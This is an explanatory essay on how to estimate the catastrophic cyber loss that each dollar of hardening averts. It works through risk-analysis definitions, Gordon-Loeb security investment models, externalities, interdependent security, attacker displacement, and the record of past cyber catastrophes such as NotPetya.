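# Estimating how much catastrophic cyber risk each dollar of hardening removes

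## What is being estimated, and why routine losses mislead

Hardening means changing a computer system, or the way people run it, so that attacks succeed less often, do less damage or take less time to repair. Power companies, hospitals, banks and water utilities all do some of it, but none can afford all of it. Governments and charitable funders who pay for other people's hardening can't afford it all either, so they have to decide which systems come first. That decision is more urgent now that AI systems can find and exploit flaws in real software, as Halstead and Righetti describe in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026).

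A hardening option is a specific, costed measure of this kind. Most security budgeting compares options by how much they reduce everyday losses from ransomware, fraud and data breaches. Comparing them by the catastrophes they prevent per dollar is narrower and can lead to the opposite choice.

### Three examples of hardening

Faster patching is probably the most familiar option. A patch is a software update that fixes a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. It protects users only after the vendor has written and released it and they have installed it. An organisation can pay to shorten the installation delay, for instance by hiring people to test and roll out updates in days instead of months. The time saved can matter. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within three months it had been used by WannaCry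 and NotPetya, two worms (malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves). Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Faster patching can't fix a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about, because no patch for it exists.

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get. A waterworks has office computers and operational technology, the computers that control pumps and valves. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends separating the two, with a buffer zone for any data that must pass between them. Someone who breaks into the office email then has no direct route to the pumps.

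CISA also tells operators to keep, and practise, the ability to run the plant by hand. American water utilities had to do this in July 2026, when attackers targeted their programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and similar equipment. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), some victims lost water pressure or had flooding, and the severity of an attack depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation. Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, disconnected them and ran the equipment manually until the problem was over. In Braham, also in Minnesota, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody there went without water, and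 the town's water tower usually holds two days' supply. Both accounts come from ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

Other utilities issued boil-water notices, as Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026). Still, CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems that month and no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). This is encouraging about manual operation in small incidents but weak evidence about large ones, because staff who can run one town's pumps by hand for a day or two may not be able to run a whole region's for a month.

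### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out a definition that engineers still use and that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry over to AI. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

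R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and assigning it a probability too. They defined probability as a degree of belief, informed by frequencies when there are any. Under this definition, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that has never happened is a meaningful statement, though it may be a badly informed one.

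*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks each scenario for an attack that uses AI into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each successful attempt does. Faster patching lowers the chance of success, while separated networks and manual operation mostly lower the damage. Attackers' use of AI can increase any of these four quantities, an effect called uplift.

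The usual way to reduce the list to one number is to calculate the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Verisk, a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers, calls the yearly figure average annual loss. In a hypothetical sector, at most one of three events happens in any year. An event costing $50 million has an 80% chance of happening, one costing $2 billion has a 3% chance, and one costing $10 billion has a 1% chance. The expected loss is $40 million plus $60 million plus $100 million, or $200 million a year. Half of that comes from the $10 billion event, which most people working in the sector will never see. Losses are called heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up much or most of the total, as they do here.

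The $200 million figure hides this because, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out, an expected value cannot show whether it comes mostly from many small losses or a few huge ones. Kaplan and Garrick went further and called it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because multiplication makes a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance look the same. They wanted the whole loss exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of a loss at least as large as each given size. Adding up the scenarios' probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, produces this curve. In the invented sector, the yearly chance of losing at least $10 billion is 1%, at least $2 billion is 4%, and at least $50 million is 84%.

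Insurers draw this curve in two versions. According to Verisk, an occurrence curve covers the largest single event of each year, while an aggregate curve covers the year's total. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the world's yearly total at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $100 billion of that is spending on defence, and the rest is spread over a great many separate incidents. Measured by yearly totals, losses are already catastrophic. An anonymous panellist in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made this complaint, saying that attacks involving AI already cost far more than a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. The complaint is fair if that level applies to totals, but it has no bearing on how likely a single ruinous event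 is.

Catastrophic harm is harm above a stated threshold, which has to apply to single events. In the examples here, an event is catastrophic if it costs at least $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya. Routine harm is everything below the threshold.

### Two options, two winners

The measure for comparing options is catastrophic loss averted per dollar:

(expected yearly catastrophic loss without the option − expected yearly catastrophic loss with it) ÷ yearly cost of the option

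Suppose the invented sector can buy one of two options, each costing $10 million a year. All the numbers are made up.

| Cost of event | Yearly chance today | With option A | With option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| $2 billion | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| $10 billion | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.80% |

Option A saves $30 million a year in routine losses, $10 million from the smallest event and $20 million from the middle one. It lowers the annual probability of the $10 billion catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $1 million a year. Option B saves only $2 million a year in routine losses, but it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $20 million a year.

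A averts more total loss than B, $31 million against $22 million, but B averts $2.00 of catastrophic loss per dollar spent against A's 10 cents. The exceedance curves also cross. The chance of losing at least $2 billion is lower with A (2.99% against 3.8%), while the chance of losing at least $10 billion is lower with B. Kaplan and Garrick drew a similar pair of curves and observed that one can't readily say which risk is bigger.

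A is the better buy for someone who bears every loss and counts every dollar alike. There are still reasons to count catastrophic losses separately. An organisation that can save $30 million by spending $10 million has good reason to buy A with its own money, so a government or funder that pays for A may be funding something that would have happened anyway. A $10 billion loss can also exceed what the victim is able to pay, leaving customers, suppliers and taxpayers to bear the rest.

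Routine losses mislead in practice mainly because people can see them. If A works, claims and repair bills fall within a year or two, and a manager can report the saving. B prevents, on average, one catastrophe every 500 years, so no one will ever see it work. A security team that learns from its own loss figures will therefore keep choosing A.

A small change in the estimated chance of catastrophe can also reverse the ranking on total loss. Suppose A always removes a hundredth of the catastrophic risk and B a fifth, however large that risk is. At a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, A has the larger total saving, but above about 1.5%, B does. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 1.5% for an event this rare, yet the choice depends on it. The expected gain from learning such a number before choosing is called its value of information.

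The average return is the total benefit divided by the total cost, but someone deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next dollar. Suppose the first $5 million spent on B lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1.0% to 0.85%, and the next $5 million lowers it from 0.85% to 0.80%. The first $5 million averts $15 million in expected losses, or $3 per dollar, and the next averts $5 million, or $1 per dollar. B's average return is $2 per dollar. If a rival option would return $1.50 per dollar on its first $5 million, the second $5 million is better spent there, even though comparing averages would favor B.

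### Where the threshold falls

The $10 billion threshold for catastrophe is arbitrary, and changing it can reverse the ranking. At a threshold of $1 billion, the $2 billion event also counts, so A's catastrophic saving rises from $1 million to $21 million while B's stays at $20 million, and A ranks slightly ahead. At $100 billion, both options score zero because none of the three events is that large.

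The thresholds in use for catastrophic harm differ by a factor of roughly 100. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. They see little consensus on the right level. The choice of threshold can affect which safeguards seem justified. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. GovAI considers this scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. Attacks costing $10 billion looked qualitatively easier, and GovAI thinks they may make a more useful trigger.

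It is probably safest to report an option's effect at several thresholds. If B beats A at $5 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If the order flips, as it does here, decision-makers should know that the ranking depends on the threshold.

Money is also a partial measure of harm. Halstead and Righetti count only economic damage, because it is easier to quantify, and leave out effects on health and international relations. A drop in water pressure can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes, but a utility's lost revenue does not include the illness that might follow, or a loss of public order after weeks without power. Some definitions of catastrophe can be met by either deaths or dollar losses. The AI company xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The Forecasting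 Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about 50 deaths or $100 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives as examples more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale harms such as the collapse of democratic norms.

These pairings were surely not meant as exchange rates, but if read that way they imply values of $10 million, $2 billion and $100,000 per death. Kaplan and Garrick allowed damage to have several dimensions. It seems better to follow them and list deaths and disorder next to the dollar figure than to convert them to dollars.

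Realistic values for this formula are hard to obtain for three reasons. First, catastrophic incidents are few, and Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, find public data too poor for proper risk evaluation even for cyber losses in general. Much of the estimation therefore relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from experts and combining them. Second, nobody knows how capable AI-assisted attackers will be during the years when a measure bought today is in service. Third, targets are interdependent, meaning that one target's security or failure changes the risk or loss of others. The benefit of an option can therefore go to sites far from the one that pays for it, or shrink if the attackers it blocks move on to a neighbour.

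## Economic models of security spending

The comparison of options A and B used invented returns. Economic theory can't measure real returns, but it gives a consistent way to relate spending to risk. It also explains why a firm's best choice can be very different from society's, and why an effective defence can save less than it seems to once attackers react.

### What one firm should spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the model that most later work starts from. A firm wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a website. An attack occurs with probability t and, if it succeeds, costs the firm λ dollars. Vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm makes no new security investment. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm can't influence t, so they combine it with λ as L = tλ. The expected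 loss before any new spending is then vL.

New spending of z dollars lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), the breach probability. Gordon and Loeb require S to fall as z rises, but by less with each further dollar. This makes sense if firms buy their most cost-effective protections first, as Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, points out. The firm's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

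[v − S(z, v)] L − z

This is largest at the spending level z* where

−S_z(z*, v) L = 1

S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar averts one dollar of expected loss, which is a marginal return of $1 per dollar in the terms used for option B.

In one example, a firm is certain to be attacked this year, and a successful attack would cost it $100 million. If the firm spends an extra z million dollars on security, the attack succeeds with probability S = 0.1/(z + 1), which is 10% with no extra spending. Spending is optimal when the last dollar averts one dollar of expected loss, so 0.1 × 100/(z + 1)² = 1. This gives z + 1 = √10, or about $2.2 million in extra spending, which lowers the breach probability from 10% to 3.2% and the expected loss from $10 million to $3.2 million. Spending another $1 million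 would avert only about $760,000 in expected loss, so it would not be worthwhile.

Gordon and Loeb also worked out how large the best spending can get relative to the expected loss vL. They did this for two families of breach function:

Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

Class II: S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This limit is easiest to derive in class II, where each dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk. The best spending is then ln(y)/y of the expected loss, where y = kvL, and that ratio peaks at 1/e when y = e. In class I the maximum is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β = 1 and rises towards 37% as β grows. The firm in the example has β = 1 and spends 22% of its expected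 loss.

According to Moore, the result has become a rule of thumb that organisations should never spend more than 37% of their expected loss on security. Even where the rule holds, 37% is a maximum and a poor target. At 37%, the firm in the example would spend $3.7 million, about 70% more than it should.

### Where the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a general limit or a peculiarity of their two families. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used counterexamples to show that it is not a general limit. He considered threats that a firm can eliminate by spending some amount b, with breach probability v(1 − z/b)^k up to that point and zero beyond it. When k is just above 2, optimal spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss, and a slightly modified version of the function reaches the same level while meeting all of Gordon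 and Loeb's conditions. Without their requirement that the second derivative be continuous, k can approach 1 and the share can approach 100%.

In the extreme case, each dollar spent removes an equal share of the risk until none is left. Suppose a threat carries an expected loss of $10 million and the firm can eliminate it for $9 million. Each dollar then averts about $1.11 of expected loss, so the firm should spend the full $9 million, or 90% of its expected loss. Taking a controller off the internet may be closer to this case than to the gradual improvement that Gordon and Loeb had in mind.

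The 37% ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independent proofs of this result. Let w be the best spending divided by the expected loss that remains after it. The last dollar averts one dollar of expected loss, and the earlier dollars each removed at least as large a fraction of the risk, so the original expected loss must have been at least e^w times what remains. Spending is therefore at most w/e^w of the original expected loss, and w/e^w never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. The argument does not apply to Willemson's examples, because the last dollars before b remove the largest fraction of the remaining risk.

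Set-up costs can also push the best level of spending above the ceiling, because Gordon and Loeb assume that even a very small sum buys some protection. If a waterworks has to pay a fixed amount F before it gets any separation between its office and plant networks, its best total spending rises by F, which is F/vL as a share of the expected loss, unless F is so large that the best choice is to buy nothing.

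A more basic problem is that Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national or public assets, or for other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. If losing $1 billion would bankrupt a firm, it would pay more than $10 million to eliminate that risk. They also left out single investments that protect several sets of information with correlated risks, which are probably among the more interesting options for anyone worried about catastrophes. Their model assumes a constant threat, although *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts.

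A government can perhaps be closer to risk-neutral than a firm, because it spreads a $10 billion loss over a whole country. It seems reasonable to keep the stopping rule for public decisions, as the rest of this section does, and drop the 37% figure.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose the breach in the example would cost society $10 billion, with everything else unchanged. The firm would bear only its own $100 million. The rest is an external cost, a loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The best spending for society on this system satisfies 0.1 × 10,000/(z + 1)² = 1, which gives z ≈ 30.6, or $30.6 million, compared with the $2.2 million the firm will spend.

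| | Firm's own choice | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss counted | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Spending | $2.2 million | $30.6 million |
| Breach probability | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Society's expected loss | $316 million | $32 million |

The missing $28.5 million would avert about $285 million of expected loss, an average of $10 per dollar, but the return falls as spending rises. The first extra million averts about $76 million, while the last few dollars each avert barely more than a dollar. A funder with a limited budget could therefore still achieve much of the benefit, provided that the firm doesn't respond to the gift by cutting its own spending.

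In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) extended the original model to include external losses. They found that counting these losses raises optimal spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. In the example, that ceiling is about $364 million, nearly 13 times the actual increase, so it is little help in deciding how much to spend.

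The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the resulting shortfall as rational underinvestment. Moore's example of industrial controllers shows why underinvesting is rational for operators. They connect the controllers to the internet against standard advice because it makes remote administration cheaper, publicly known attacks have been rare, and society bears part of the cost if something goes wrong. Customers also can't tell a secure utility from an insecure one, so they don't pay extra for security.

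Moore also describes a case in which liability rules seem to have changed behaviour. American banks have long had to refund customers for disputed card transactions, while British banks could more easily blame the customer, and Britain had more fraud per person. The comparison covers only two countries and routine harm, but it fits the theory, since the banks that bore the losses had more reason to prevent them.

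### AI in the spending models

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, adds AI to this kind of model, though it is the firm's own AI and not the attacker's. A firm chooses how widely to deploy an AI system and how much to spend on securing it. Choi assumes that more capable systems get broader access to data and more authority to act, and that the firm's internal controls haven't caught up. A breach of a more capable system then does more damage. With capability θ and an index λ for how severe breaches are, the best spending on defence for each unit of deployment is

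√(λθ) − 1

whenever λθ is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. Defence per unit of deployment therefore rises with capability. Total defence may not, because the firm may also decide to deploy less.

In Choi's formulas, greater capability can raise or lower total defence. With λ = 2, the value Choi uses to illustrate healthcare, doubling capability from 1 to 2 raises defence per unit from 0.41 to 1.00 and reduces deployment from 1.17 to 1.00, so total defence about doubles, from 0.49 to 1.00. With a more severe λ of 2.9, the same change raises defence per unit from 0.70 to 1.41 but reduces deployment from 0.59 to 0.18, so total defence falls from 0.42 to 0.26. These index numbers illustrate the mechanism, and Choi doesn't present them as estimates for any industry.

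The model's distinction between two kinds of security measure is more useful. Monitoring and incident response lower the chance of a breach and count as yearly spending. Separating data and limiting what each system may touch lower λ, the damage that a breach can do. Choi argues that forcing firms to spend more on security would raise the yearly spending without necessarily lowering λ, and favours standards for containment instead. For catastrophic harm, limiting the spread of a breach may be worth more than preventing a few small ones. Choi assumes a passive attacker, so the model can't show how defence should respond when attackers themselves get better AI.

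The Gordon-Loeb model can give a partial answer if uplift is treated as an increase in vulnerability, v. If uplift doubled v in the earlier example from 10% to 20%, the firm's optimal spending would rise from $2.2 million to $3.5 million, but the breach probability after that spending would still rise from 3.2% to 4.5%.

That example uses a class I function, and a class II function can lead to the opposite recommendation. Gordon and Loeb describe a class II case with a potential loss of $400,000, in which spending is worthwhile only if vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. The firm should spend about $47,000 at 50% vulnerability but nothing at 80%, because the information is then too expensive to protect. The breach function therefore determines whether a firm facing better attackers should spend more on defending a system or give up on it, and Moore notes that Gordon and Loeb chose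 their functions for mathematical convenience.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

Firms can impose external costs on each other. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied firms whose risk depends on what other firms do, with airline security as their leading example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb transferred from a careless partner airline. Connected computer networks have the same problem.

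Imagine two identical firms. A firm without protection has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach in a given year. Protection costs $19 million and stops direct breaches completely, but it doesn't stop one that arrives through the other firm's network. If the other firm has no protection, the chance of such contagion is 0.1. A breach costs the victim $100 million. Each firm's expected cost, including any protection it buys, is then:

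| | Other firm protects | Other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | $19 million | $19m + $10m = $29 million |
| This firm doesn't | $20 million | $20m + (0.8 × $10m) = $28 million |

If the other firm protects itself, protection is the cheaper choice, at $19 million against $20 million. If it doesn't, going without is cheaper, at $28 million against $29 million. "All protect" and "none protect" are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by switching alone. Together, the two firms pay $38 million if both protect themselves and $56 million if neither does.

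The result depends on the 0.8 in the bottom right cell, which reflects an assumption that the damaging event can happen only once. Heal and Kunreuther specify this when they extend the analysis to firms that differ. In the 20% of cases where a direct breach has already ruined an unprotected firm, contagion adds no further loss, so protection is worth less to a firm whose neighbour may ruin it anyway. If losses added up instead, going without protection would cost $30 million and protection would be the better choice in every case. The assumption fits malware that wipes every machine better than it fits repeated thefts of data.

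Protection is worth less to a firm when more of its neighbours are unprotected. If each unprotected neighbour brings an independent 0.1 chance of contagion, protection is worth $20 million × 0.9, or $18 million, with one such neighbour and $20 million × 0.9¹⁰, or about $7 million, with ten. Kunreuther and Heal find that in some situations the incentive to protect approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

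When neither firm is protected, a promise to pay one of them slightly more than $1 million towards its protection makes protection its cheaper choice. Once that firm is protected, the other will pay for its own protection without help. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call this tipping and show that the smallest group of firms whose change of behaviour tips the rest is also the cheapest such group. In the two-firm example, about $1 million of outside money eliminates $56 million of expected loss.

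Dividing $56 million by $1 million would nevertheless exaggerate the return, since the firms pay the other $37 million. A funder concerned only with its own budget can count just its $1 million, but a government comparing costs and benefits for society should count all $38 million. The result also depends on a narrow cost range, because two stable outcomes exist only if protection costs between $18 million and $20 million. Below that range both firms protect themselves without help, and above it neither will, even if the other does.

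### Attackers who choose their targets

In all the models so far, firms can prepare for the threat, but it doesn't react to their defences. Many real attackers look at a firm's defences and choose another target. Displacement is the share of blocked attacks that attackers redirect to other targets or methods.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of launching one serious attack, on either a power company or a port. A successful attack would cost $20 billion at the power company and $16 billion at the port, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Attacks on an unprotected target always succeed. Hardening either target costs $10 million a year and makes it safe. If neither is hardened, the attacker would choose the power company, so the expected loss is 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year.

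| Hardened | Saving with no displacement | Saving with full displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Power company only | $100 million | $20 million |
| Port only | $0 | $0 |
| Both | $100 million | $100 million |

With full displacement, hardening the power company sends the attacker to the port, where the expected loss is $80 million. This saves only $20 million, or $2 per dollar spent. Hardening the port alone saves nothing, because the attacker was never going there. Hardening both saves $100 million, or $5 per dollar, even though the separate savings add up to only $20 million. Once the power company is hardened, hardening the port saves $8 per dollar.

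Security measures can also prevent less loss together than the sum of what each would prevent alone. If faster patching and separating networks would each prevent 80% of the expected loss at a site, and they work independently, together they would prevent 96%. The catastrophic loss an option averts per dollar therefore depends on what else is in place, and anyone who ranks options should recalculate after each purchase.

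Terrorism researchers worked out much of this theory. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender that protects several sites without knowing exactly what the attacker values, while the attacker can see the defences. More protection at one site raises the chance of an attack at the others. The defender may do best to leave some sites undefended, and does better with one central budget than with a separate decision at each site. The defender also gains by making its defences public, because this lets it steer the attacker. Protection that displaces attacks harms other firms, and a firm that ignores this harm may protect itself too much. The opposite happens in Kunreuther and Heal's model, where breaches spread between firms and each firm protects itself too little because it ignores the benefit to its neighbours.

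*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) finds that, in the basic case, the defender should make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible. In the example above, that means spending on the power company only until the expected damage from an attack on it matches the port's. Reducing the attacker's chance of success there from 100% to 80% is enough, since 80% of $20 billion is $16 billion. Reducing it further, even to zero, prevents no more damage until someone also protects the port. Powell also considered measures that protect every site at once, such as border security. A rough counterpart in computing is a fix to software that both targets use, which an attacker can't avoid by switching between them.

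In *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not*, Golany and colleagues (2009) argue that a defender facing random hazards should spend money wherever it buys the largest reduction in expected loss, while one facing an attacker who picks the worst target should first reduce the largest potential losses. Cyber risk includes both kinds of hazard, and the models don't show in what proportion. A worm like NotPetya spreads without selecting the most valuable victims, so hardening one target may displace little of that risk onto others, but displacement may be large for a military unit that wants to cause a blackout. Moore suggests that hardening could even lower everyone's risk slightly, because fewer ransomware gangs will succeed if more firms defend themselves well.

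Defenders also get to respond after an attack. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, set out defender-attacker-defender models with three steps. The defender hardens some parts of a system within its budget, the attacker disables whatever will hurt most, and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible. In symbols, the problem is

min over defences, max over attacks, min over ways of operating: loss

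Spare capacity, manual operation and fast recovery come in at the last step. This step also undermines the common practice of ranking components by importance and protecting them from the top down. Suppose station A alone serves one city, and losing it would cost $10 billion. Stations B and C serve a second city and can each cover for the other, but losing both would cost $16 billion. The attacker can disable any two stations. Hardening only A saves nothing, because the attacker would disable B and C anyway. Hardening only B or only C saves $6 billion. A list ranked by these savings would therefore start with B and C, but hardening both still saves only $6 billion, while hardening A and B saves all $16 billion. Estimating the cost of a real failure requires models of cascading failure, because the cost depends on how the failure spreads through a network.

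### Finding flaws or responding faster

Most hardening budgets have to divide money between preventing break-ins and cleaning up after them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this choice for a defender protecting an AI system. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender commits to a rate of finding flaws, m, and a rate of repairing break-ins, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search for a flaw.

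The two sides then race. If the defender finds the flaw first, no harm results. If the attacker wins, it profits from the flaw until the defender repairs the damage, which takes 1/μ units of time on average. The attacker gives up searching altogether when

m × μ ≥ (gain per unit of time × search productivity) ÷ cost of effort

where all three quantities on the right belong to the attacker. Discovery and repair multiply each other, so a defender can deter the attacker with a lot of either or a moderate amount of both. The formula also gives a way to think about uplift. If AI halves the attacker's cost of searching, the defender needs twice the product of discovery and repair to deter it. If AI also doubles the attacker's productivity, the defender needs four times as much.

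Majumdar and Chavan calculated what a defender should buy as attacks get cheaper. When attacks were very cheap, the best plan put all the new money into repair. Compared with a plan that could fund only discovery, it cut the expected time under attacker control from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost, including both spending and losses, from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan funded both discovery and repair. Compared with a discovery-only plan, it cut the expected time under attacker control from 0.58 to 0.25 units but left the chance of compromise at 58%, so a measure that counted only successful break-ins would have missed the improvement.

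Deterrence isn't always worth its price, even when the defender can afford it. Ebel and Mitra had already modelled the gap between the cost of deterring an attacker and the amount a defender should spend. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, too, the best plan often lets some attacks continue.

The case for repair depends heavily on the assumption that losses grow in proportion to how long a compromise lasts. This is plausible for spying or slow data theft, but less so for malware that destroys thousands of machines within hours, where most of the damage may come before any repair team can act. The model's units and parameters are illustrative, and it assumes that the attacker's only alternative to attacking is to do nothing. In reality, an attacker deterred by one defender may attack another instead, in which case the country as a whole may gain little.

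### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Many official risk assessments use a much simpler-looking formula, in which risk equals the probability of an attack (threat) times the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) times the damage it does if it succeeds (consequence). Murray and colleagues' breakdown into attackers, attempts, success and damage is similar but more detailed.

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* that the formula can't guide defensive spending well. His central objection is that threat isn't a fixed number when the attacker chooses the target, because that choice depends on how vulnerable each target is and what its loss would do. In the example of the power company and the port, the threat to the port is zero today, so the formula gives it zero risk. Once the power company becomes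 safe, the threat to the port rises to 0.5% a year. An analyst who scored both targets once and allocated money by those scores would miss this change.

Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlation between its terms. Suppose that in half of all years attackers have a new technique, which gives a 2% chance of an attack and a 90% chance that it succeeds. In the other years no one attacks, and an attack would have only a 10% chance of succeeding. The average threat is 1% and the average vulnerability is 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. The true yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.9%, nearly twice as high. AI could create this kind of correlation by making attacks both more common and more likely to succeed.

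The reply is that the product can still be used to calculate the risk in a fixed scenario. If the analyst specifies the attacker, target, method and existing defences, and defines vulnerability as the chance that the given attack succeeds, multiplying the terms is ordinary probability. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute considerably, to whether the product can predict what a new defence will save. It can't if the analyst changes the vulnerability but leaves the threat as it was.

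### The form of the answer and the missing numbers

Together these models give the comparison of hardening options a definite form. For a set of options H, the catastrophic loss averted per dollar is

Σ [T₀V₀C₀ − T_H V_H C_H] ÷ yearly cost of H

The sum covers every scenario above the threshold. T, V and C are threat, vulnerability and consequence without the hardening options, and the subscript H marks their values with the options in place. C must include losses that fall on others, T_H must reflect how attackers react to the hardening, and V_H must allow for breaches through someone else's network. H is a set of options because the gains from each option can't be added together. To decide what to buy next, a buyer compares the total for H with and without each candidate.

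Theory can't supply the values of these terms, and the results are very sensitive to them. In the $10 billion example, the breach function was 0.1/(αz + 1) with α equal to 1, and the best level of spending was $30.6 million. If money is ten times as productive, the best level drops to $9.9 million, because a small amount already removes most of the risk. If it is a tenth as productive, the best level rises to $90 million, and if it is a thousandth as productive, nothing is worth spending. In the example of the power company and the port, the same option saved either $100 million or $20 million a year, depending only on displacement.

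Moore suggests calculating break-even points for the unknown values, or surveying experts systematically. Willemson advised later researchers to look for breach functions that match real situations, and expected these to differ between applications. Finding such functions requires data on how losses changed after organisations spent money on security. Moore found very few studies that measure financial losses other than changes in share prices, and considers the effect of security investment on those losses a largely open question.

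## What past losses say about rare disasters

To use these models, an analyst needs a yearly probability and a cost for each catastrophic event. The record of past cyber disasters, the obvious source for both, is short, and most of its cost figures are poor.

### The largest losses so far

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. The list leaves out attacks that caused large losses at a single company. Most of the events were worms or viruses, but one, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, began with a system error rather than an attack.

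Johansmeyer collected 93 cost estimates from 20 sources. Many of the sources are popular articles about the worst computer viruses. These articles tend to repeat each other's numbers and rarely explain them. Ten events have a single estimate or several nearly identical ones. For most of the others, Johansmeyer picked the figure whose source seemed most credible, which sometimes meant guessing. For example, the only source for the 1998 Chernobyl virus gives a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer chose $1 billion and called this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

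The 24 losses add up to about $356 billion, an average of $14.8 billion. A summary table in the same article adds up to $378 billion, so the total is uncertain. Other published figures come from older editions of the list. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gave a total of $326.4 billion in 2024 prices and an average of $13.1 billion, down from $14.8 billion in the edition before that. That earlier average matches the one for the 24 losses, although the two editions include different events.

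Johansmeyer concludes that cyber catastrophes are manageable. All those on the list together cost only slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. Because the harm depends largely on how long systems stay down, Johansmeyer thinks spending on recovery may do more good than spending on prevention. In 2023 Johansmeyer also argued that cyberattacks differ from physical warfare because their damage can be reversed. This seems less true of damage to machines than of damage to economies. A Ukrainian official cited by Halstead and Righetti said that NotPetya wiped 10% of the country's computers and that half of those could not be recovered.

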